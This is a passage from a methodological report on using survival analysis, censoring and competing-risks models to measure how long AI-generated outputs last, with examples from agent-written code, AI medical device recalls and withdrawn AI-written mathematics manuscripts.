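Studying only the outputs that have failed underestimates how long outputs last, even though the lifetimes of failed outputs are complete, because it leaves out those that have survived. In the worked example, the three failures lasted 33 days on average, but an estimated 63% of outputs last at least 90 days. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, the lines that somebody modified had lasted a median of 40 days, but this is not the median life of all lines, because most had not changed at all.

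Gurov measured how this shortcut affects research on why some lines last longer. He tested which of fifteen features of a line, such as its nesting depth and token count, were associated with slower removal. An ordinary regression of lifetime on the features can use only removed lines. It explained 3.0% of the variation in the logarithm of lifetime, and one feature had a statistically significant effect. He then fitted a Cox model, a survival model that estimates the factor by which each feature multiplies the hazard, to all the lines, including censored ones, and found six significant features.

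The regression estimated the opposite effect for three of those six. In the Cox model, expression statements (such as a bare function call) leave the code sooner than other lines, but the regression estimated that they last 77% longer. None of the three reversals was statistically significant, so the evidence that the regression misses real effects is stronger than the evidence that it reverses them.

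A sample of removed lines is biased towards short-lived ones. A line added two months before the data ends can be in the sample only if it was removed within those two months. Any feature that has become more common recently will therefore seem to shorten a line's life.

Gurov also tried treating every censored line as if it had been removed on its last day of observation. That gave four significant effects, and the resulting model was the worst of the three at ranking lines by how long they last. A classifier that predicts only whether a line lasts one year would have to discard the 41% of lines observed for less than a year. The crudest form of the error, calculating lifetimes only from code that has already disappeared, is now uncommon in research on code. Of the 22 published studies Gurov reviewed, 15 used survival methods and only 3, all early, made this error.

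### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The same methods apply to products as well as outputs, including medical devices that contain AI. In the United States, nearly all of these devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require tests on patients beforehand. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, matched 950 cleared devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database. It found 182 recalls, of which 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance.

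The 43.4% is a share of recalls, and the 182 recalls involved only 60 devices, some of them many times over, so it doesn't show that AI devices often fail in their first year. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of recall-free survival, which includes all 950 devices, is 96.6% at one year, so about 3.4% of devices have a recall in that time. The estimate is 93.5% at three years and 91.8% at five. That puts the share of devices recalled within five years at 8.2%, which is higher than the 6.3% (60 out of 950) from a simple count, because many devices had been on the market for less than five years and the simple count treats them as if they had got through all five.

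The share of recalls in the first year also depends on how long the devices have been available. If recalls arrived at a steady rate, and half the devices had been on the market for one year and half for two, two-thirds of all recalls would fall in a device's first year, even though the first year was no more dangerous than the second. Lee and colleagues note that devices cleared after 2022 had limited follow-up. They also note that 43.4% is about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices, but the lower rate comes from a study of devices from 2008 to 2017, and part of the gap may reflect a difference in follow-up.

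Lee and colleagues are still right that recalls cluster soon after clearance. The 43.4% is poor evidence for this, but the survival curve shows more first recalls early on. A device with no recall so far had a 3.4% chance of one in its first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

They also estimate that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. They used a logistic regression on whether a device had ever been recalled, and adjusted for time only by separating devices cleared in 2020–2024 from older ones. A device cleared in early 2024 therefore counts the same as one cleared in 2020 if neither has been recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI-enabled devices, instead estimated hazards of recall, which account for time on the market. It also found more recalls among devices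 with missing information about clinical studies.

### 722 manuscripts after one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

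At that point three manuscripts had failed and 719 were censored at an age of one day, so the estimate of S at one day is 719/722, or 99.6%. This estimate describes the first day accurately, but it is consistent with almost any failure rate over the first year. If the same daily hazard continued, 78% of the manuscripts would fail within a year. If mathematicians had already found every fatal error, the share that failed would stay at 0.4%. The three withdrawals also come from a single mistake, so they provide about as much information as one withdrawal.

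Later counts rule out the steady hazard. It would have led to about a hundred withdrawals by November 12, but there were still three on that date, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. The result also depends on what counts as an event. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported on October 10 that 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Counting repairs as well as withdrawals raises the share of proofs with an event within four days from 0.4% to about 2.4%.

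Somebody has to find an error before a paper is withdrawn, and few people can check any one of these papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which may or may not belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The paper also describes another AI-assisted proof, in which three AI reviews found nothing wrong before OSVerify caught an error that broke it. Five weeks without a new withdrawal is therefore good news about the manuscripts, but it also partly reflects how quickly people read them.

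### Average event-free time

A survival curve gives a probability for every age, and people often want one number. The mean lifetime is out of reach in the example of ten outputs, because it depends on how long the last four will hold out. There is no median either, as the curve never falls to one half. Restricted mean survival time gets round both problems. It is the average event-free time up to a fixed age, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to that age, because each day adds the share of outputs that are still event-free on it. For the ten outputs and the first 90 days, the area is

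10 × 1 + 20 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.7875 + 30 × 0.63 = 70.5 days.

So an output averages 70.5 good days out of 90. Averaging the ten observed times gives only 57 days, because that treats each lost output as if it had failed on the day it disappeared.

The restricted mean can distinguish between groups of outputs that have the same survival rate at the end of a study. The two imaginary agents from earlier each had 80 of 100 outputs left after three months, but agent A's failures all came in the first month, while agent B's came a few at a time. With each failure placed at the end of its month, the restricted mean over three months is 2.60 months for A and 2.83 for B. The gap depends on the age chosen. If each agent's month-three hazard held for another three months, the restricted means over six months would be 5.00 and 5.02, nearly eliminating B's advantage. An analyst should therefore fix the age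 before seeing the curves, and choose one that the follow-up reaches.

### Outputs that never fail

The formulas so far leave open whether every output fails eventually. Some can't. If the event is withdrawal because of a mathematical error, a correct proof will never have it, however long anyone waits. Medical statisticians have models for this situation, which they call cure models because a cured patient never relapses. If a share p of outputs never fails and the rest have the survival function U(t), then for the whole group

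S(t) = p + (1 − p) × U(t).

As U falls towards zero, the curve flattens out at p instead of falling all the way.

A computer-checked Lean proof can place a paper in the share that never fails only if the code proves the right theorem. About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting Xena's post, reports 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. An error in the rest of that paper could still lead to a withdrawal. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the code protects a paper, because more than half of all the papers had none and the three shared one error.

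Estimating p from failure times alone takes long follow-up. The curve for the ten outputs is flat from day 60 to day 90, which fits a model in which 63% of them never fail. A second model, in which every output eventually fails at a constant rate, fits the data almost as well. Three failures in 570 output-days give a daily hazard of 0.0053, so S(90) is 0.62 under the second model, one percentage point below the first. After a year, 63% of outputs would still be working under the first model and 15% under the second.

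## Telling replacement from reversion and repair

The Kaplan-Meier estimator treats an output that leaves a study as one that could still fail unobserved. This assumption is reasonable for code whose project has gone private, because the code still exists and somebody may yet revert it, but it is wrong for code that a developer has replaced. If a project merges an agent's date-parsing function in March and a developer swaps it for a library call in May, nobody can revert the function in June, because it is no longer there.

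Replacement is then a competing event, an ending that makes the event of interest impossible. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016), a tutorial for heart researchers, gives the classic example of a patient who dies of cancer and so can no longer die of heart disease. For merged code, reversion undoes an output and restores the earlier state. Replacement puts something new in the output's place, whether or not the output was faulty. Repair corrects a defect by changing part of the output and keeps the rest, so developers can still revert or replace the output later.

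### The ten outputs again

In the earlier example of ten outputs, three failed, on days 10, 30 and 60, and three left the study while still working, on days 20, 40 and 50. Suppose the failures were reversions, the output that left on day 20 was lost from view, and developers replaced the two that left on days 40 and 50. If an analyst censors all three that left, Kaplan-Meier gives a 90-day survival of 0.63, which implies that developers reverted 37% of the outputs.

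That 37% would apply if no outputs were replaced. The calculation shifts the weight of each replaced output to the outputs that remain, as if the replaced ones could still be reverted at the same rate as the rest.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator extends Kaplan-Meier to several kinds of ending. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* describes the calculation as two steps. The first is to find the share of outputs still in place just before each age, counting both reversions and replacements as endings. The second is to multiply that share by the fraction of at-risk outputs that developers revert at that age. The sum of these products up to a given age is the cumulative incidence of reversion, the share of all outputs that developers have reverted by that age.

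| Day | What happens | At risk | In place just before | Reverted so far | Replaced so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | reversion | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | lost from view | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 30 | reversion | 8 | 0.90 | 0.2125 | 0 |
| 40 | replacement | 7 | 0.7875 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| 50 | replacement | 6 | 0.675 | 0.2125 | 0.225 |
| 60 | reversion | 5 | 0.5625 | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| 90 | four still in place | 4 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.225 |

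By day 90, developers have reverted 32.5% of the outputs and replaced 22.5%, and the other 45% are still in place. Only the output lost to follow-up on day 20 has its weight redistributed among the outputs still being tracked.

### Quick replacement and the count of reversions

The cause-specific hazard is the rate of one kind of ending among outputs that have not ended in any way. For reversion it is

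h₁(t) = Pr(reversion between t and t + Δ, given no ending before t) / Δ,

as the interval Δ shrinks to zero. Censoring replaced outputs does no harm here, because a replaced output really has left the group whose reversion rate the analyst is measuring. The trouble starts when someone turns that hazard into a share of outputs and ignores the other hazard. With h₂ for replacement, and H₁ and H₂ for the cumulative hazards, the share still in place and the cumulative incidence of reversion are

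S(t) = exp(−H₁(t) − H₂(t)),

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h₁(u) S(u) du.

At each age, the rate of reversion applies only to the outputs that are still there. If both hazards are constant, the integral comes to

F₁(t) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × (1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t)).

Suppose a busy project has a reversion hazard of 0.02 a month and a replacement hazard of 0.08. The formula gives a probability of reversion within 12 months of 0.2 × (1 − exp(−1.2)), or 14.0%. One minus Kaplan-Meier, with replacements censored, gives 1 − exp(−0.24), or 21.3%. A quieter project might have the same reversion hazard but a replacement hazard of only 0.02.

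| After 12 months | Busy project | Quiet project |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion hazard per month | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Replacement hazard per month | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reverted | 14.0% | 19.1% |
| Replaced | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Still in place | 30.1% | 61.9% |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier for reversion | 21.3% | 21.3% |

An output in place at the start of a month faces the same reversion hazard in both projects. Quick replacement lowers the share of outputs reverted in the busy project without making the outputs any better, so ranking the projects by that share would wrongly favor the busy one.

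One minus Kaplan-Meier is the same for both projects, but it isn't the proportion of outputs that actually ended in a given way. In the busy project it gives 21.3% for reversion and 61.7% for replacement, a total of 83.0%, when only 69.9% of the outputs have ended. By month 24 the total is 123%. Austin and colleagues found a gap of similar size in real data. Among 16,237 patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure, one minus Kaplan-Meier put the five-year risk of cardiovascular death at 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%. They think the choice of method needs careful attention once competing events affect more than about 10% of the sample.

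Which quantity to use depends on the decision. A team choosing between two agents wants the cause-specific hazard of reversion, because the share of outputs reverted also depends on how fast the team replaces them. A maintainer planning for next year's reversions wants the cumulative incidence, because replaced outputs won't need reverting.

### The Fine-Gray model

A third quantity, the subdistribution hazard, exists mainly for the sake of regression. It is the rate of reversion among outputs that nobody has yet reverted, and this group includes the outputs that developers have already replaced:

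λ₁(t) = f₁(t) / (1 − F₁(t)),

where f₁ is the speed at which F₁ is rising. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, admit that keeping such cases "at risk" has puzzled many people ever since Fine and Gray introduced their model. The reason for the odd definition is that it restores the simple link between hazard and risk, F₁(t) = 1 − exp(−Λ₁(t)), where Λ₁ is the cumulative version of λ₁. The Fine-Gray model assumes that a feature, such as having an agent as author, multiplies λ₁ by the same factor at every age. A factor above 1 then always means a higher cumulative incidence.

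The two hazards differ by what statisticians call the reduction factor, which Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine-Gray models*, write as

λ₁(t) = h₁(t) × S(t) / (1 − F₁(t)).

With two kinds of ending, the factor is the share of the nominal risk group that is still in place. At month 12 it is 30.1 / (30.1 + 55.9), or 0.35, in the busy project and 0.76 in the quiet one. The busy project's subdistribution hazard is therefore 0.46 times the quiet project's, although outputs still in place face the same reversion hazard in both. This ratio falls from 1 at the start to 0.94 after one month and 0.69 after six, because replaced outputs keep accumulating in the busy project's risk group.

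A Fine-Gray ratio below 1 can therefore mean fewer reversions among the outputs in place, or faster replacement. In Austin and colleagues' heart data, cancer had a ratio of 0.82 for cardiac death in the Fine-Gray model and 0.96, not significantly different from 1, in the cause-specific model. The Fine-Gray ratio was lower because cancer raised the hazard of non-cardiac death by 85%, so fewer of these patients lived long enough to die of heart disease. In simulated heart trials, *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) found that the two ratios differed more as the competing event became more common. Austin and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of hazard for every kind of ending, so that readers can see where a difference in incidence comes from.

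### How lines end, and a missing database join

Gurov sorted about two million lines by the first thing that happened to them. A local edit affects at most twenty lines of the file, and a bulk edit affects more.

| First event | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Removed with the whole file | 15.3% |
| Removed in a bulk edit | 10.3% |
| Deleted in a local edit of 1–5 lines | 3.9% |
| Deleted in a local edit of 6–20 lines | 4.3% |
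| Rewritten in a local edit | 12.3% |
| Rewritten in a bulk edit | 5.0% |
| Reformatted only | 2.6% |
| None before observation ended | 46.3% |

These are raw shares of lines followed for very different lengths of time, so they aren't cumulative incidences at any particular age, but they do show how mixed the endings are. Nearly half of the lines that had an event were removed with their file or in a bulk deletion, which usually reflects a decision about a module or feature. Pooling the endings can reverse a result. Lines with more tokens are removed more slowly (a hazard ratio of 0.839 in Gurov's model). But if moved and rewritten lines also count as dead, more tokens seem to shorten a line's life (1.124), because formatters rewrap long lines and developers edit them in place.

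Gurov wanted the cause-specific hazard of removal, so a rewritten line should have left the risk group on the day of the rewrite. His program was supposed to look up that day in a separate table of rewrites, but the database join to that table was missing, so each rewritten line stayed at risk until its repository's last commit. A line rewritten in its second year, in a repository observed for ten, was counted as surviving removal for eight more years, although it no longer existed.

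Epidemiologists call such follow-up immortal time. The error affected 19.8% of the lines in Gurov's survival sample and added an average of 1,081 days of follow-up to each affected line. The Fine-Gray model keeps replaced items at risk in the same way, so Gurov had in effect fitted one unintentionally. When he later fitted an actual Fine-Gray model, he got the same faulty estimates.

| Hazard ratio of removal for token count | First 90 days | After a year |
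|---|---|---|
| Rewritten lines kept at risk | 0.755 | 0.691 |
| Rewritten lines censored at the rewrite | 0.789 | 0.896 (not significant) |

The error made the protective effect of having more tokens seem to grow as lines aged, but in the corrected analysis it fades. The cause is the same one that lowered the two projects' ratio from 1 to 0.46. Lines with more tokens are rewritten more, and rewritten lines that are still counted as surviving build up with age and dilute the removal rate. Import and export statements more than a year old appeared even better protected, with a ratio of 0.499, but that effect also lost its significance after the correction.

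Gurov found the problem by comparing the database query, line by line, with the definition in his draft. No program had crashed and no diagnostic had flagged it. He advises others to be suspicious when a feature makes a competing event more likely and its protection seems to strengthen as lines get older. The Fine-Gray model's estimates were sound as statements about how many lines end in removal, but Gurov had read them as statements about what makes an existing line last.

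### Agent and human code, cause by cause

Xia and Miller applied both methods to their 182 repositories. They used a classifier to label each ending by the purpose of the commit that changed or deleted the line. Corrective work covers bug fixes, security fixes and reversions. A ratio above 1 in this table means that kind of ending was more common for agent code than for human code.

| Kind of ending | Fine-Gray ratio (95% interval) | Cause-specific HR (95% interval) |
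|---|---|---|
| All corrective work | 1.46 (1.02–2.08) | 1.49 (1.05–2.12) |
| Bug fix | 1.45 (1.02–2.07) | 1.51 (1.06–2.16) |
| Security fix | 1.18 (0.81–1.72) | 1.20 (0.82–1.75) |
| Reversion | 1.39 (0.55–3.49) | 1.42 (0.57–3.54) |
| New feature | 0.71 (0.49–1.02) | |
| Refactoring | 0.75 (0.54–1.04) | |
| Style and formatting | 0.48 (0.33–0.68) | |
| Merging, releases and versions | 0.28 (0.16–0.51) | |

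The two corrective ratios nearly agree. They would differ if agent lines reached other endings much faster or slower than human lines, but Xia and Miller found no significant difference in the overall rate at which lines end. So the extra corrective work on agent code isn't a side effect of some other ending being rare.

The absolute difference is modest. By 180 days after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. The gap opened almost immediately after the merge. The lower ends of the intervals for corrective work and bug fixes are also barely above 1, so the data are compatible with almost no difference.

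The reversion estimate of 1.39 is too imprecise to show that projects revert agent code more often than human code. Its interval runs from 0.55 to 3.49, so projects could be reverting agent code at anywhere from about half to more than three times the rate of human code.

The result for feature work is harder to interpret because Xia and Miller fitted cause-specific models only for corrective endings. The Fine-Gray ratio of 0.71, whose interval includes 1, could mean that developers build on agent lines less often, or that something else ends those lines first. Bug fixing can't explain much of the reduction, because an additional 1.3% of lines lost to bug fixes is far too few to cut the incidence of feature edits by 29%.

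Bonneville and colleagues object in general to fitting a separate Fine-Gray model for each kind of ending, which is what Xia and Miller did. Because nothing links the models, the predicted shares can add up to more than 100%. In one of their examples, 25% of the baseline group eventually has the first event and 50% the second. A feature that multiplies both subdistribution hazards by 1.65 raises these to 38% and 68%, a total of 106%. Bonneville and colleagues show that the assumption of a constant ratio can hold for two competing events at once only under restrictions such as limited follow-up. They prefer to model all the cause-specific hazards and combine them into cumulative incidences, which can never exceed 100% in total.

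The damage to Xia and Miller's analysis is probably slight. They used the ratios to compare two groups, not to predict what would happen to individual lines. Most lines in both groups were still unchanged at the end, so the total was well below 100%. Bonneville and colleagues also say that the two approaches may differ little when follow-up is short or censoring is heavy. A table with cause-specific ratios for every kind of ending would still have been easier to interpret.

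### Would the replaced outputs have failed?

A team that wants to replace fewer outputs would also like to know how many of the replaced outputs developers would eventually have reverted if they had left them alone.

Each output can be modeled as having two ages fixed in advance: the age at which developers would revert it if they could not replace it, and the age at which they would replace it if they could not revert it. The records show only which event came first and at what age. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that infinitely many joint distributions of the two ages fit such records, however many there are. One of these distributions always has independent ages and fits perfectly, so the good fit of a model that assumes independence is not evidence that the ages are independent.

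Tsiatis gives an example with two causes of death in which the probability of surviving the first cause past age t₁ and the second past age t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂). If the first cause acted alone, 67% would live past age 4. An analyst who observes both causes and assumes they are independent would calculate 30%, even with unlimited data and correct arithmetic.

The assumption is often hard to defend. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* notes that the death of a spouse probably tells us little about whether the couple would have divorced, but a death from heart disease may well tell us something about the person's risk of cancer, because the two diseases can share causes. Replacement of code looks more like the second case. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, make the same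 point about machines. A power cut may have nothing to do with the state of a component, but a competent engineer replaces the parts that look likely to fail. Gurov likewise warns that if rewriting and removal share causes he did not measure, his models can't show how often lines would be removed if none were rewritten.

One option is to report a range, as for outputs lost from view. For the busy project, the share reverted by month 12 is 14.0% if developers would otherwise have reverted none of the replaced outputs by then, and 69.9% if they would have reverted all of them. Bedford and Meilijson call these limits Peterson's bounds, and narrowing them requires an assumption beyond what is in the records.

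Assuming that reversion would have a constant hazard if nothing were replaced narrows the bounds a little. Under a result of Bedford and Meilijson's, that hazard then lies between 0.02 and 0.10 a month. Independence between replacement and reversion gives 0.02, the most favourable value, so they warn against treating it as typical. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 21.3% assumes independence and is in this sense a best case.

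*Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) offers a more useful range. The analyst chooses limits for the ratio of two hazards, the reversion hazard that replaced outputs would have had if left in place, divided by the hazard of those that stayed. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier answer. If the ratio lies between one half and 2, the busy project's figure lies between 17.8% and 27.5%. In data on 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of cardiovascular causes, the same limits narrowed the range for the estimated share surviving a heart attack past 51 months from 17–43% to 26–36%. The limits are still a judgement, but a maintainer can debate whether the functions replaced last year were twice as prone to reversion as those kept.

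Data about the outputs can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which explanatory variables make the hypothetical lifetimes identifiable. This requires assuming a form for the model, for example that each variable multiplies the hazard by a constant, which is a strong assumption for software projects.

The non-identifiability result does not apply to the cause-specific hazard or the cumulative incidence, which Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos (2020) call the basic identifiable quantities in *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*. Both describe what actually happens to outputs, including replacement, and they are enough for most practical questions.

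### Replacement because of a defect

Replacement is often a response to failure, although this report has so far treated it as a neutral event that gets in the way of observing one. Suppose an agent's invoicing function rounds some totals wrongly. The developer who notices could revert it or patch the rounding, but decides that the function is a mess and writes a new one, with the commit message "rewrite invoicing". A study that treats every replacement as a competing event will record the original function as replaced without having failed.

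Classifying endings correctly can matter more than the choice of estimator. If every reversion in the busy project and a quarter of the replacements were due to defects, then defects end outputs at a rate of 0.04 a month and other causes at 0.06. By month 12, defects have ended 28.0% of the outputs, twice the 14.0% found by counting only reversions. If half the replacements were due to defects, the figure is 41.9%.

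The solution is to record both what developers did at each ending and why. The study can then count endings caused by a defect as the event of interest, whether developers reverted, repaired or replaced the output, and treat endings for other reasons as competing events. Recording the action also lets the study report reversions separately.

It is hard to recover the reason for a code change afterwards. Classifiers that work from commit messages make many mistakes, and the message may not mention the defect. Gurov cites studies of comments in which programmers admit to leaving a shortcut in the code. One study counted the comment as removed when somebody deleted the whole file, but later research found that such removals are often accidental and nobody had fixed the shortcut. It is easier to ask at the time of the change. A project could require each pull request that replaces merged code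 to state whether the old version was faulty and, if so, which issue describes the fault. If developers provide this only sometimes, the project could use the regression methods of Bakoyannis and colleagues for data in which some causes are missing.

Analysts should write down a rule for mixed cases before the analysis. For example, a developer may rewrite a function to add a feature and mention that the old version also leaked memory. One workable rule is to count a defect if the old version would have needed a fix even without the feature.

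Code also has an advantage over patients, because the repository keeps the replaced version and a team can run later tests against it. If a September test exposes a fault in a function that somebody replaced in May, the function was faulty, whatever they wrote in the commit message. The test doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the fault and reverted the function, but it does provide evidence about outputs that would otherwise drop out of the record as neither good nor bad.

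### Repair first, reversion later

An analysis of first events stops at the first repair, but many outputs stay in use after that, and some later fail. A multi-state model also covers what happens after the repair. It has a set of states and a hazard for each possible move between them. For merged code, the states could be "in place as accepted", "in place after repair", "reverted" and "replaced". Medical statisticians call the simplest version, with one intermediate state and one final state, an illness-death model.

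Leave replacement aside and let unrepaired outputs have a repair hazard of 0.05 a month and a reversion hazard of 0.02. Repaired outputs turn out to be shakier, with a reversion hazard of 0.04. After 12 months:

- 43.2% are in place and have never needed a repair;
- 31.2% are in place after a repair;
- 16.2% went straight to reversion;
- 9.4% were repaired first and reverted later.

Developers have reverted 25.7% of the outputs in all. An analysis that stopped at the first event would report 16.2% and miss more than a third of the reversions. It would also miss the most useful fact for a maintainer, which is that a repaired output deserves more suspicion than one that has never needed a repair. (With these hazards, anyway. Real repairs might just as well leave an output safer than before.)

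A model of reversion after repair must specify whether the hazard depends on the output's total age, the time since the repair, or both. The simplest models use total age alone. That is a poor assumption if bad patches tend to fail within days, because a patch in month ten would then briefly raise the risk in a way that total age can't predict.

Gurov's data show how a study that stops at the first event can mislead readers who are thinking of a line's whole life. An earlier version of his analysis reported that more than half of all lines are never deleted. That was fair for lines exactly as written, since the Aalen-Johansen estimate of the share that ends in deletion is 49.1%. But that estimate treats a rewrite as the end of a line, and the rewritten version may be deleted later. His first correction, a Kaplan-Meier median that censored lines at the rewrite, was no better, because it estimated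 how long lines would last if nobody ever rewrote them. His median of 3.0 years avoids both problems because it follows each line through all its rewrites until the last version is deleted.

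## How long to watch, and which outputs a window admits

The median line in Gurov's repositories lasts three years, and no study of agent code has been able to follow lines for that long. Rahman and colleagues list the periods that published studies have used. Popescu and colleagues checked whether new lines were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a bug-fix PR in the same file within 30 days, and Kraishan counted follow-up commits for 90 days. Rahman and colleagues' own data cover at least five months for every line, and Xia and Miller's data span almost thirteen months.

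Each of the shorter windows ends when an output reaches a set age, so every output gets the same amount of follow-up. The two longest windows each end on a set calendar date, so outputs that arrive later get less follow-up.

### Failures that each window can see

A three-day window is long enough to catch a broken build, or a function that crashes the first time anyone calls it. It also catches unfinished work. Devin's changes to its own merged code come a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits, and 14 continued the original task or did the next one in a series. Copilot's changes to its own code come at a median of 42 days, and only 6 of the 20 they read were follow-on work of this kind. A three-day window would catch about half of Devin's changes to its own code and at most 22% of Copilot's, and many of those changes are unrelated to defects.

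The code also has to run before it can fail. A thirty-day window usually includes one monthly billing run, and a ninety-day window usually includes one quarterly report. Rahman and colleagues stop watching on December 31, 2025, so a year-end routine merged that July is followed for five months and may not run in that time. A mistake in how the code handles February 29 will normally go unnoticed until 2028.

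The AIDev data show how much a two-week window misses. This table from Rahman and colleagues weights every PR equally. The supervised assistants are Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, for which a developer sets each task and checks the result. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Code from | Modified within 14 days | Modified by December 31, 2025 | Part visible at 14 days |
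|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 8.3% | 24.1% | 34% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% | 32% |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% | 28% |

Anyone who stopped at two weeks would have missed about two-thirds of the modifications and seen a gap of only 1.3 percentage points between the supervised assistants and people, compared with 10.4 by December. Part of the later gap comes from the shorter follow-up of the assistants' code, but in comparisons within repositories the difference also builds up only after the first two weeks, so the hazard ratio changes with age.

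### GitClear's two-week churn

GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code changes, made the two-week window popular. It counts a line as churned if somebody pushes it to a repository and then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, applied this definition to 153 million changed lines. Churn was 3.3% in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. The report's 7.1% for 2024 is a projection from a quadratic curve that an OpenAI model fitted to the earlier data.

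These figures cover all code, whether people or AI wrote it. To connect them with AI, Harding and Kloster assumed that Copilot's share of use was zero in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and found a correlation of 0.98 between that share and churn. This is weak evidence, because almost any two quantities that rise over the same three years will correlate strongly.

The 5.5% also isn't comparable to the 9.6% for human code in AIDev. GitClear measures from when a developer writes and pushes the code, which may be well before a merge, and it may not count small edits. Rahman and colleagues measure from the merge and count any edit.

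Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, came closer to a direct comparison, using 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025 and usage records from the AI tools. Developers who did not use AI churned 9 lines a week, regular users 87 and the heaviest users 173. Regular users churned 9.4 times as much as non-users and produced 4.2 times as much on a combined measure of output, so they churned about 2.2 times as much per unit of output. Harding warns that heavy users are often senior developers or work at startups, and that churn has many causes, including changing product plans. A developer who spends a week prototyping will probably use more AI and rewrite more code, even if the AI makes no more mistakes than she does.

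GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 2024 and again reported rising churn. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), Harding says churn has since risen "only somewhat".

The measure's main advantage is speed, since January's figure is complete by mid-February. It suits a team that wants early warning of changes in its own habits, as long as nobody treats it as a defect rate.

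### A longer window admits different outputs

A study with a fixed closing date has to drop the outputs that arrived late if it requires longer follow-up. Rahman and colleagues tested how this affects the comparison between Devin's lines and human lines across all their repositories. A hazard ratio (HR) below 1 means that projects modify Devin's lines later than human lines.

| Devin PRs included | Follow-up | HR (95% interval) |
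|---|---|---|
| All 412 | To December 31, 2025 | 0.90 (0.43–1.89) |
| The 270 with at least eight months | To December 31, 2025 | 1.70 (1.00–2.90) |
| The same 270 | First 150 days only | 1.72 (1.01–2.92) |
| All except the largest | To December 31, 2025 | 1.42 (0.87–2.34) |

The HR rises from 0.90 to 1.72 because the eight-month rule excludes 142 PRs, which hold 61.7% of Devin's lines. Deterioration in Devin's code after five months doesn't explain the rise, because the HR stays at 1.72 in the third row, which ignores failures between the fifth month and the end. If those failures had raised the HR, ignoring them would have brought it back towards 0.90.

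Most of those lines come from one PR to the open-source project pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and later commits modified only 4.8% of them. Leaving out just that PR raises the HR from 0.90 to 1.42. The intervals are wide and the comparison mixes different projects, so this is not strong evidence that Devin's code is worse. Within repositories, the median HR across 22 ways of measuring it stays between 0.91 and 1.06 whether the study requires five, eight or ten months.

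All but two of the supervised assistants' 1,055 PRs were merged between May and July 2025, so an eight-month follow-up rule would keep only three. A six-month rule keeps 760, and the code in those PRs still tends to last longer than human code.

It is usually better to keep every output and use whatever follow-up each one has, as the Kaplan-Meier estimator does. The study should then report how many outputs remain under observation at each age, and which agents produced them. If it compares a short window with a long one, it should use the same outputs for both, as in the second and third rows of the table.

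### Age and calendar time

While an output ages, its surroundings change too. A project may lose its main developer, adopt a new scanner or hand its maintenance to a better agent. LeadDev reports GitClear data on 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, in which changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell by 74%. If developers now leave old code alone, a two-year-old line looks more durable in 2026 than a line of the same age did in 2023, although the code is no better. (Some of the fall may only reflect a flood of new code, if GitClear measures these changes as a share of all changes.)

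The share of revisions made to young code can also rise because developers write more new code. Harding and Kloster found that 64.7% of the lines developers revised in 2022 were less than two weeks old. In 2023 the share was 71.3%. Suppose a team writes 1,000 new lines, revises 100 of them within two weeks, and also revises 50 older lines. Two-thirds of its revisions are to young code. If it writes 2,000 new lines and still revises 10% of them within two weeks, it revises 200 young lines and the same 50 older ones, and the share rises to 80%.

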